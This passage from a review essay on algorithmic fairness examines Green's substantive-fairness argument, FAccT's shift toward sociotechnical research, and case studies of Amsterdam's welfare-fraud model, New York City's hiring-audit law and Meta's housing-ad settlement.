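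### Green's escape from the impossibility

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, tries to turn the criticism into a method. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most fairness research examines one decision in isolation, looking only at what goes in and what comes out. Green calls this *formal algorithmic fairness*.
2. Researchers who work this way have two replies to the theorems. Some choose calibration and treat the decision as a fair contest. Others balance the metrics against one another, and say that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles".
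3. For both, the best case is a perfect predictor. But if discrimination has left Black people in conditions that lead to more crime, a perfect predictor will satisfy both calibration and equal error rates and still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail.
4. The conflict between metrics is so troubling because an oppressed group more often has the trait that counts against people, *and* because the decision punishes people who have it.
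5. Reformers can work on either condition. A *relational* response reduces the difference between groups before the decision. A *structural* response reduces the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision.
6. Only after choosing reforms should anyone ask whether an algorithm would help.

Green calls this *substantive algorithmic fairness*, after theories of substantive equality, which aim to end domination and oppression rather than just treat like cases alike. In the pretrial case, the relational response includes better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which he cites as reducing crime. The structural response includes detaining fewer people and offering high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Algorithms might identify people who need help, or help clear old criminal records faster.

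The earlier example of two groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 50% and 30%, can show what such reforms would achieve. Suppose the tool keeps its positive predictive value of 60% and false negative rate of 40%, and the county at first detains everyone the tool flags. In the table, the "needlessly detained" are detained people who would not have been arrested again.

| | Needlessly detained, first group | Needlessly detained, second group | Share of people with no new arrest |
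|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 200 | 120 | 40% and 17% |
| First group's base rate falls to 40% | 160 | 120 | 27% and 17% |
| County ends detention in three-quarters of cases | 50 | 30 | 10% and 4% |

Both reforms reduce the harm, the structural one by a great deal, but the conflict remains. In the last row, which assumes that the exempted cases are typical of the rest, a harmless person in the first group is still 2.3 times as likely to be in jail as one in the second.

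Green does not dispute the theorem. He avoids the predicament that makes it matter by asking why so much depends on a prediction, rather than which errors to equalise. This is reasonable when a county can detain fewer people. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites research in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. If those findings hold generally, pretrial detention is an unusually favourable case for his method.

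Scarcity makes other cases harder. In Johnson County's mental health outreach, giving one person a place meant denying it to someone else. Green suggests that society should relieve the pressure on college admissions by creating more routes to a comfortable life without a degree. That would make a rejection less damaging, but a popular college would still have more applicants than places and need some way to choose among them.

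Green acknowledges that he offers no precise roadmap, that many desirable reforms will probably be out of reach in the short term, and that his method does not end all moral conflict. He describes the method as an expansion of formal fairness rather than a complete rejection of it. If neither the disparity nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy, his flowchart directs the designer back to the usual metrics. The method is incomplete when a hierarchy does exist but reform is years away, because judges still have many cases to decide in the meantime. If a court uses a score for those decisions, it needs a threshold, and Green gives no rule for choosing one.

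### Diagnosis or legitimation?

Some of the critics' statements amount to the moderate claim that metrics are diagnostic tools and should not define fairness. Fazelpour and Lipton call many metrics "useful diagnostics" that can alert people to disparities worth investigating. The New York study by Arnold and colleagues uses statistics this way to examine human judges. Many formal researchers could accept this claim, and Hardt and colleagues had themselves proved a limit on what such metrics can detect.

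The better reply is that a diagnosis doesn't oblige anyone to act. A county that learns of unequal errors can promise to look into them and then do nothing. The 80% rule has more force, because an employer who falls below the ratio may have to justify the test. The metric has legal consequences without settling whether the employer acted fairly. This seems a better model for regulators than a certificate or a warning that anyone can ignore.

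The strong claim is that formal work helps unjust institutions survive by making them look fair. Fazelpour and Lipton describe how a company can choose one parity metric, meet it, and use the result to deflect criticism. The hiring firm Pymetrics claimed on the basis of demographic parity alone that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Green argues that risk assessments legitimise detaining people for crimes they might commit, and so hinder less punitive alternatives.

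The mechanism is plausible, and the Pymetrics claim is indefensible, but the claim is evidence only that a company misused a metric. To show that metrics have prolonged an unjust practice, the critics would have to compare places that adopted them with similar places that did not, and neither paper does. Statistical analysis can also help reformers. Green himself lists ProPublica's investigation among the analyses that could support structural reform by exposing the false promises of risk tools, and he credits statistical studies of police stops with helping the movement against stop-and-frisk. Pymetrics was vouching for its own product by a standard it had chosen, whereas ProPublica had obtained the county's records and had no stake in a favourable result.

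## How far did the field turn, and why?

The critics wanted researchers to study courts, hospitals and employers as well as models. Publication records roughly show whether researchers did so. Most of the evidence concerns the field's main interdisciplinary meeting, the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT).

### From workshop to conference

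FAccT grew out of FAT/ML, a one-day workshop that Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2014. Hardt co-wrote the paper on equalized odds two years later. The organisers asked in the NeurIPS workshop description, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias, and "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" They hoped for new thinking "within machine learning itself", but they also called the workshop interdisciplinary and put legal and moral questions on the agenda.

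Formal fairness was one interest among several from the start, and the talks were more varied than the organisers' questions suggest. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel, described the talks in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Sorelle Friedler presented a mathematical method that ranks people within their own group and uses only that rank. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an agency had applied the same algorithm to everyone. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment in which simulated men saw far more Google advertisements related to highly paid jobs than simulated women. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups and policymakers in Washington.

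Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, trace further FAT/ML workshops at machine-learning and data-mining conferences up to 2018, when the subject also gained its own conference. FAccT first met that February at New York University, under the name FAT\*. Its website already described its subject as "socio-technical systems", a year before Selbst and colleagues published their critique. The organisers invited papers from computer science, statistics, the humanities and law, though the first topic on their list was still techniques for "fairness-aware data mining". One of the two keynote speakers in *FAT 2018*, dblp's listing of the proceedings, was Deborah Hellman, the legal scholar who defends error-rate ratios as evidence of unfairness.

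The first FAccT conference drew 450 people. For the second, in 2019, the organisers added a track for law, policy and "Humanistic/Critical Analysis", which they advertised to historians of computing in SIGCIS's call for papers. By 2024 the organisers were also inviting work on structural inequity and on the environmental and economic effects of computing.

FAccT's 2026 call for papers lists "algorithmic fairness and bias" as one of 36 topics, alongside labour, licensing, environmental impacts, and value alignment. The conference still welcomes statistical and theoretical research, but it excludes work without "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems". A paper offering only a new definition of fairness and a proof would now be out of scope, although it would have directly answered the 2014 workshop's question. The 2027 call keeps the same rule.

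The stated scope has therefore changed a great deal. But a call for papers shows what organisers want, which may differ from what researchers submit.

### What researchers published

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined all 224 papers in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and gave each paper one or more labels. Jon Kleinberg, a co-author of the theorem about risk scores, also co-wrote this study. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, while transparency and accountability were each a topic of 26%. The study classed 61.3% of the papers as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 9.9% as law.

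Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, as the early definitions had, and few dealt with fair procedure. The data were also familiar. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used American census data on income and 13 used the COMPAS data. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original empirical data.

These figures pool four years, so they do not show change over time. To track that, Laufer and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found that law, social science and ethics grew over the period, with much of that growth in 2021, and that accountability grew every year. Fairness and machine learning dominated the proceedings throughout.

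Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, looked for a different kind of change. They examined 526 papers from FAccT and a neighbouring conference, AIES (Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society), over the same four years. They called a paper *concrete* if it discussed ethical questions through an existing use of a technology, particular groups of people, or a particular social setting. They called it *abstract* if it relied on universal principles, thought experiments or a mainly mathematical account of fairness without such a context. The share of concrete papers rose from 41% to 59%, but the two conferences followed different paths:

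| Share of concrete papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| FAccT | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
| Both | 41% | 50% | 50% | 59% |

The overall rise came from AIES. FAccT ended about where it began, though its 2018 figure is based on only 16 papers. Similarly, the share of papers that mention no unequal harm from algorithms fell from 70% to 34% at AIES but rose from 12% to 22% at FAccT.

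A "concrete" paper is also not necessarily sociotechnical. The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues would probably count as concrete because it examines a real program and its effect on Black patients, but its methods are statistical. Hedden's argument about coins in two rooms would count as abstract, although it contains hardly any mathematics. Legal and philosophical papers can be abstract too, which may be why law and ethics grew at FAccT while the share of concrete papers did not.

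Some of the other labels depend on the reader's politics. Kit Rodolfa and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to predict who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could prepare to help. Birhane and colleagues, who argue that critical approaches are the most promising, put this project in their "inadequate" category because they thought it paid too little attention to racism in the justice system. Two people labelled most of the papers and agreed closely, but this only shows that they applied the guidelines in the same way.

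### The conference since 2021

FAccT has since grown quickly. It received 725 submissions in 2024 and 812 in 2025, and accepted 24.1% and 26.8% of them, according to FAccT (2025). In 2026 it accepted 325 of 985, or 33%, which is more papers in one year than in the first four years together. FAccT (2026) attributes the higher acceptance rate to better submissions and to a new chance to revise: 216 of the accepted papers went through a second round. It also gives the main focus that the authors of accepted papers chose:

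| Main focus | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

Only one of these areas, system development and deployment, explicitly covers the theoretical analysis of algorithms, and it accounts for a tenth of the papers. This share cannot be compared directly with the earlier 61.3% for science and engineering papers, because the two figures measure different things. An audit of a hiring program's error rates belongs under evaluations, for example, and interviews with the program's users might too. More than half of the papers submitted in 2025 carried the evaluations label, and the organisers complained that they learned little from it. To compare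 the periods properly, someone would have to apply Laufer and colleagues' labels to the newer papers.

In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) studied every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. In these statements, authors describe the parts of their identity or background that may have affected their research. The practice is borrowed from the social sciences and is meant to encourage reflection. Its use rose dramatically in 2024, after the organisers recommended it, but many authors listed aspects of their identity without discussing any effect on the work, and few reflected on their ties to industry.

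### Where the formal work went

Formal research continued as FAccT widened its scope. Liu and colleagues' model of lending, Kearns and colleagues' method for subgroups, and the paper that introduced multicalibration all appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, a few months after the first FAT\* meeting. In 2025, Jiang and Dobriban were still testing ways to satisfy several metrics at once, and in 2026 Smola and Smola published a new impossibility result.

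Software engineers have also taken up fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 studies and reports that output has risen significantly in recent years. Free toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn let developers calculate the standard metrics and adjust a model to meet them. The ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization, a venue close to FAccT, serves economists and theorists. In LMU Munich's *Call for Papers* for the November 2026 meeting, the organisers ask for social science as well as work that uses optimisation and mechanism design (the mathematics of designing rules such as auctions).

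Part of the apparent turn may reflect researchers choosing different venues. If theorists send their proofs elsewhere, FAccT becomes more sociotechnical even if the total amount of formal research grows. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' survey worried about a related effect, that a separate conference would isolate researchers who care about values from the rest of computer science.

### New minds or new people?

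Some researchers changed direction. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian worked on the ranking method presented in 2014 before they co-wrote the paper on abstraction traps. Kleinberg proved that three fairness conditions conflict, and later helped write a review that calls for more work on governance and accountability. Neither example shows a researcher abandoning mathematics, and Kleinberg's review uses plenty of statistics.

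None of the publication studies follows individual authors over time, so they cannot show how common such changes were. A field's balance can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose technical researchers publish 60 papers a year at a conference and everyone else publishes 20. If everyone else's output grows to 100 papers while the technical researchers still publish 60, the technical share drops from 75% to 37.5%.

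The organisers did a good deal to bring in new people. Besides the 2019 track, they let authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, because legal scholars and social scientists often need to publish in journals. They accept Word documents as well as the LaTeX that computer scientists prefer, and they recruit reviewers for each focus area. These efforts and the growth in submissions make it likelier that the field turned because new people joined than because many existing researchers changed their views.

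Laufer and colleagues' survey also suggests that the groups remained distinct. One respondent described a conflict "between those who see incremental progress as progress" and those who want a revolution. Another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Respondents rated developing algorithms high for intellectual merit but lower for its effect on society and as a priority for the future. Three-quarters of them had a scientific or technical background, so some technical researchers probably shared the critics' doubts. But Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people and only 60 (6.5%) replied, and people with strong feelings about the conference may have been more likely to answer.

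Relations between disciplines may have improved since. In a 2025 online poll by Dudy and colleagues, a majority agreed that FAccT does well at respectful exchange between disciplines. But the 128 participants were self-selected, and their number equals about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main online discussion channel.

### Did the theorems cause the turn?

It would make a neat story if mathematicians had proved that fairness was impossible and researchers had then turned to institutions. The critics' own writings give little support to it:

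| Work | Main objection | Use of the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Selbst and colleagues (2019) | Developers leave out the social setting | Conflicting definitions appear in one of five traps |
| Green and Hu (2018) | Formulas hide moral choices | They warn against concluding that every choice is equally good |
| Hoffmann (2019) | Researchers copy the narrow habits of antidiscrimination law | The argument does not need them |
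| Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) | A gap does not show its cause or who should correct it | One application of a wider argument |
| Green (2022) | Researchers examine decisions in isolation | Starting point |
| Birhane and colleagues (2022) | Abstraction hides harm to marginalised people | A passing mention of incompatible definitions |

Only Green's 2022 paper starts from the impossibility result, and his main objection doesn't depend on it, because that objection also applies to a perfect predictor. Even if the proofs were wrong, judges would still overrule scores unevenly and police records would still be unreliable.

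In the earlier debate over fair tests, Darlington proved that the leading criteria conflicted, but researchers did not go on to found an interdisciplinary field that studied employers and universities. A conflict between definitions is evidently not enough to turn researchers towards studying institutions. The theorems of 2016 may still have helped by showing technical readers that no algorithm could remove the need for a moral choice, and the dispute over COMPAS gave the critics a well-known example.

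The arrival of law and social science fits the dates better. Lawyers, policy advocates and social scientists took part in the 2014 workshop, two years before the theorems, and the conference later invited them in growing numbers. This explains how the balance of papers changed, but not why these people came or why computer scientists welcomed them.

Politics explains part of the turn. The organisers of the 2014 workshop presented it as a response to the White House report on big data, to which Robinson and Yu had contributed through their work with civil rights groups. The report called for "technical expertise to stop discrimination", so the first political push favoured formal work at least as much as critique. Later events are harder to connect to the change. Researchers submitted papers for the 2021 conference a few months after the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed,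 and law and social science stood out in the topic model that year. Yet the share of FAccT papers that Birhane and colleagues classed as concrete peaked at the 2020 meeting, held before the protests, and fell the next year.

Distrust of technology companies is well documented, but mostly from 2021 onwards, which is too late to explain why the field opened to other disciplines. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a research paper; she says Google fired her. Several respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey later warned that companies could adopt narrow measures of fairness to excuse existing practices, and one wanted limits on corporate researchers' role in organising the conference. This distrust probably made critical work more attractive and formal guarantees less credible, particularly when a company offered them.

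The turn has not led to a break with industry. A Google researcher was among the four program chairs in 2026, and another is among those for 2027. At a public meeting during the 2025 conference, a speaker who raised concerns about corporate money received a standing ovation, but votes on the subject in Dudy and colleagues' poll were much more divided. On a proposal to rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, 72% disagreed and 3% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have been defending help for poorer attendees rather than sponsorship itself.

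## What did metrics and institutional reform achieve in practice?

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a fairness correction on real welfare applicants and let outsiders examine the results, which is unusual. Rotterdam, which had a similar model, told reporters that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

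Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals, in which biased algorithms had harmed innocent people, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of Smart Check in 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave them several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applicants. The technical findings are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

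The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find problems in a larger share of its investigations. Smart Check used 15 details about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnicity, and sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. The investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, but a flag did not mean refusal. The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those records were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, and the city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

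For the original model, the figures were:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |

As with COMPAS, which group can claim unfair treatment depends on which row is compared. Dutch applicants do worse on predictive value, while non-Dutch applicants do worse on everything else. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

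A weakness of that measure is that it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigation. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. Even if the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, then among applicants with nothing to investigate, 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants would have been flagged.

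Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

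The city then reweighted the training records so that the model would learn a weaker link between nationality and suspicion. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the rest. This worked on the older applications, where the two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal. But the gap in predictive value grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. Lighthouse Reports calls the conflict between measures mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the theorems, because a better model can still improve several measures at once.

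From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time carrying out real investigations. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city also investigated more people than before and found problems about as often as caseworkers had. In late November, it announced that it would shelve the project.

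The excess of flags has a likely explanation. The training records contained far too many suspicious cases, so the threshold was too low, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has explained the reversed bias. The pilot also replaced the caseworkers' screening completely, which left no comparison group, so the city could not tell whether the caseworkers would have been fairer in those months. (The reporters' figures have a limitation too. Privacy law obliged the city to run their tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.)

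Reweighting therefore failed as a repair, but measuring fairness did help. The city discovered the new bias because it kept counting wrong flags during the pilot. It had also committed, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Without the counts, the city might not have noticed the problem, and it might have carried on anyway if it had not planned to make that decision.

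### Accusations without appeal

Equal error rates would have done little to help the people accused in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. In the 2010s the authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the consequences in January 2021. Narayanan cites the case as an example of missing procedural protections. Systems of this kind often rely on flawed data, and the people they accuse have no opportunity to appeal.

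Suppose an agency using a model wrongly accuses 100 families in each of two equally large groups. The model passes a test for equal rates of wrong accusation, even though 200 innocent families have been accused. Adding an appeal process that clears 80% of them would leave 40, without any change to the model. But appeals can also be unequal. If families in one group have better access to lawyers, appeals might clear 90 of them and only 60 in the other group, leaving 10 and 40 still accused. The agency would need to compare the groups' results to notice this, so an appeal process does not make the metrics redundant.

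Narayanan observes that reformers have found it much harder to win such protections than to get statistical disparities fixed. Appeals require staff, and agencies often automate to reduce staffing. He also describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when the tool makes mistakes, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

### Hiring audits in New York City

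Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The audit compares groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor reports the share of each group that the tool selected or, if the tool scores applicants, the share that scored above the median. A group's *impact ratio* is its share divided by the highest share of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8, the minimum under the 80% rule. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

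The test for scoring tools is easy to pass because it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144*, before the law took effect, that the measure could miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, so they had an interest in more elaborate tests, but the arithmetic supports their warning.

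Missing data can also change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.9. But if another 40 applicants, all women, left the question about sex blank and only eight of them advanced, the true rate for women is 53 out of 140 and the ratio drops to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and showed that missing answers could often hide a breach of the 80% rule in this way.

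Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules do not specify whether an audit must cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the tool alone would fall into the framing trap described by Selbst and colleagues, because a recruiter could overrule the tool mainly for candidates from one group without changing the tool's impact ratio.

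Few employers published audreports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The others may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell a lawbreaker from an employer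 with nothing to report.

Nearly all of the published impact ratios were above 0.8. But in a companion study, some audit firms said that many or even most tools on the market breach the 80% rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad ratios, because fines under Local Law 144 are at most $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a bad ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

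In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the responsible agency had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI. According to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The post also says the city had received only two complaints in two years. The city may now be doing more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises firms to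 list the hiring tools they use.

Even with better enforcement, the audits would not test whether a tool can identify good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Narayanan suspects that some products are not much better than random selection. Retorio, a program that assesses applicants from video, gave the same video much higher scores after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance.

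Local Law 144 did not require employers to meet a fairness metric, so it is poor evidence about what happens when they have to. It tested whether publicity alone would change their behaviour. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether discrimination had risen or fallen, because employers controlled what the public saw.

### Meta's advertisements

A court settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, came closer to enforcing a metric. Meta's software decides which users see an advertisement, and researchers had shown that it could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser had asked for a neutral audience. In 2022 Meta and the US Department of Justice agreed on a limit for housing advertisements. Meta works out how showings of a typical advertisement would be divided among the users the advertiser wants to reach. An advertisement's *variance* is the share of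 its showings that would have to move from one group to another to match this division. If the expected division is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Among housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, Meta must keep the variance to no more than 10% for 91.7% by sex and 81% by estimated race.

To meet these targets, Meta built a system that adjusts the bids made on an advertiser's behalf in the auctions for users' attention. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside the company in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran each advertisement twice, labelling one copy as a housing advertisement, which switched the correction on. They used six advertisements, including one for a hair product and one for golf, and repeated the test with three audiences drawn from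 North Carolina's voter records. Measuring race and sex separately gave 36 pairs.

Without the correction, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. The method makes Meta's results look somewhat better than they were. Imana and colleagues could not see the company's expected division, so they estimated it from the average of the corrected advertisements, which lie close to their own average. But the change is visible without this estimate. The audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the correction and 43–44% Black with it.

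However, the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it than before. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, making groups more equal by giving less to the better-off group without giving more to the other. If the same happens to an advertisement for flats, fewer people of every race will hear about the flats.

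The settlement allows this because it counts showings rather than people. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many times it is shown. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that Meta could exempt the 19% of advertisements with the most showings from the racial limit, which would exclude 79% of all showings. They do not claim that Meta has done so, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. Meta pays the official reviewer, who checks summary figures that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs.

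Meta also applies the system voluntarily to advertisements for jobs and credit. When Imana and colleagues relabelled the hair-product advertisement as one of these, its audience was still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. The system thus missed the limit that it had met under a court settlement. This part of the study covers only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that legal compulsion matters a good deal.

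The loss of reach was avoidable. The researchers tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. The loss therefore came from the measure and from how Meta met it, and a better measure, such as the number of people reached in each group, could correct part of it. This case also provides the strongest evidence of the three because it has pairs with and without the correction, while Amsterdam lost its comparison group when the pilot began and New York never had one.

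### Has institutional reform done better?

Critics who want to change institutions also have to show results, and New York City's Local Law 144 partly tests their approach. The law required independent audits, public reports and notice to the people affected, much as many critics recommend. These measures failed because employers could decide whether the law covered them, and the city waited for complaints from applicants who often did not know that a tool had assessed them.

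The effects of bail reform have been measured better, and they are mixed. Kentucky's law on risk scores and release without cash bail led to only a small rise in releases, which faded. The places Green cites that stopped seeking detention for lesser charges did better, since they saw no increase in reoffending. Narayanan thinks each kind of institution needs its own reform movement, but concedes that such movements "seem to have a mixed track record".

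Kentucky's experience is also a reason for caution about promises based on simulation. Kleinberg and other colleagues calculated in 2018 that replacing judges' predictions with an algorithm's could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, and reduce racial disparities at the same time. A simulation can apply the algorithm's ranking to every defendant, but a legislature has to work through judges, who may go back to their old habits.

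Some critics propose more radical reforms but offer no measurements. The sociologist Jenny Davis, in *Algorithmic reparation*, says that "fairness isn't working" and wants designers to start from historical injustice and try to redress it. Her evidence is that bias persists despite large grants and many papers. But bias has also persisted through decades of antidiscrimination law and protest, yet few people conclude that these achieved nothing. To show that fairness research has failed, she would need some idea of how much bias there would be without it. Her proposal may be right about what justice requires, but she does not name a programme that has tried it and measured the effect.

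### Where the law stands

Metrics have more force when a court or regulator will act on them, and US federal agencies have become less willing to do so. Under *disparate impact* law, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended this. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of such rules, including those in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Trump's order does not repeal the statute, so workers themselves can still sue employers.

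Some states have moved the other way. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in the same month, so employers there must be ready to justify a tool that has a discriminatory effect, whatever federal agencies do. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI as a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect, and has banned using postal codes as a stand-in for protected groups (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Connecticut has passed a broad AI law that covers hiring tools.

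New York State's change could affect how employers respond to Local Law 144. A poor impact ratio is now more useful to a rejected applicant, so employers have a reason to replace tools that produce one. They also have a stronger reason to keep audits with poor results off their websites, unless the city checks.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies less on lawsuits after harm occurs. It will require "high-risk" systems to be registered with the European Commission. Narayanan considers the Act's approach to accountability for these systems comprehensive, but he thinks it may end in "compliance theater". The Act's requirements for high-risk systems have yet to be tested in practice.

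### Narayanan's case for a third wave

In an essay written in August 2025 for a collection published in 2026, Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He looked for cases in which someone identified a discriminatory algorithm and adequately fixed it, and found few. Meta's system is one, though he refers readers to Imana and colleagues for its faults. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program that was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool that may have flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and the threat of legal action for these results.

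In most other cases, Narayanan argues, discrimination by an algorithm was not the real problem. Sometimes the institution works badly, as when an employer has no good way to choose staff and buys software to hide the fact. Sometimes people lack an explanation or an appeal. Sometimes the public disagrees about what is owed to whom. In 2016, for example, journalists found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost, which leaves the question of how far a retailer should have to compensate for a history of segregation. A researcher can write a definition of fairness to match almost any answer, but Narayanan thinks the answer has to come from democratic politics.

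He judges the movement from examples, which probably understates what it achieved, because a bank that finds and corrects a bias before launch doesn't make the news. Fairness tests also helped to stop Smart Check, a faulty system, but that case doesn't fit neatly into a list of repaired algorithms.

The claim in Narayanan's title is more philosophical and resembles that of Selbst and colleagues. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, so looking for it in a model's statistical properties is "effectively a category error." He is right that statistics about a model can't certify a system as fair, but a part can matter to the whole without having all the whole's properties. Testing a car's brakes is worth doing even though it doesn't show that the roads are safe. The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues was a test of this kind.

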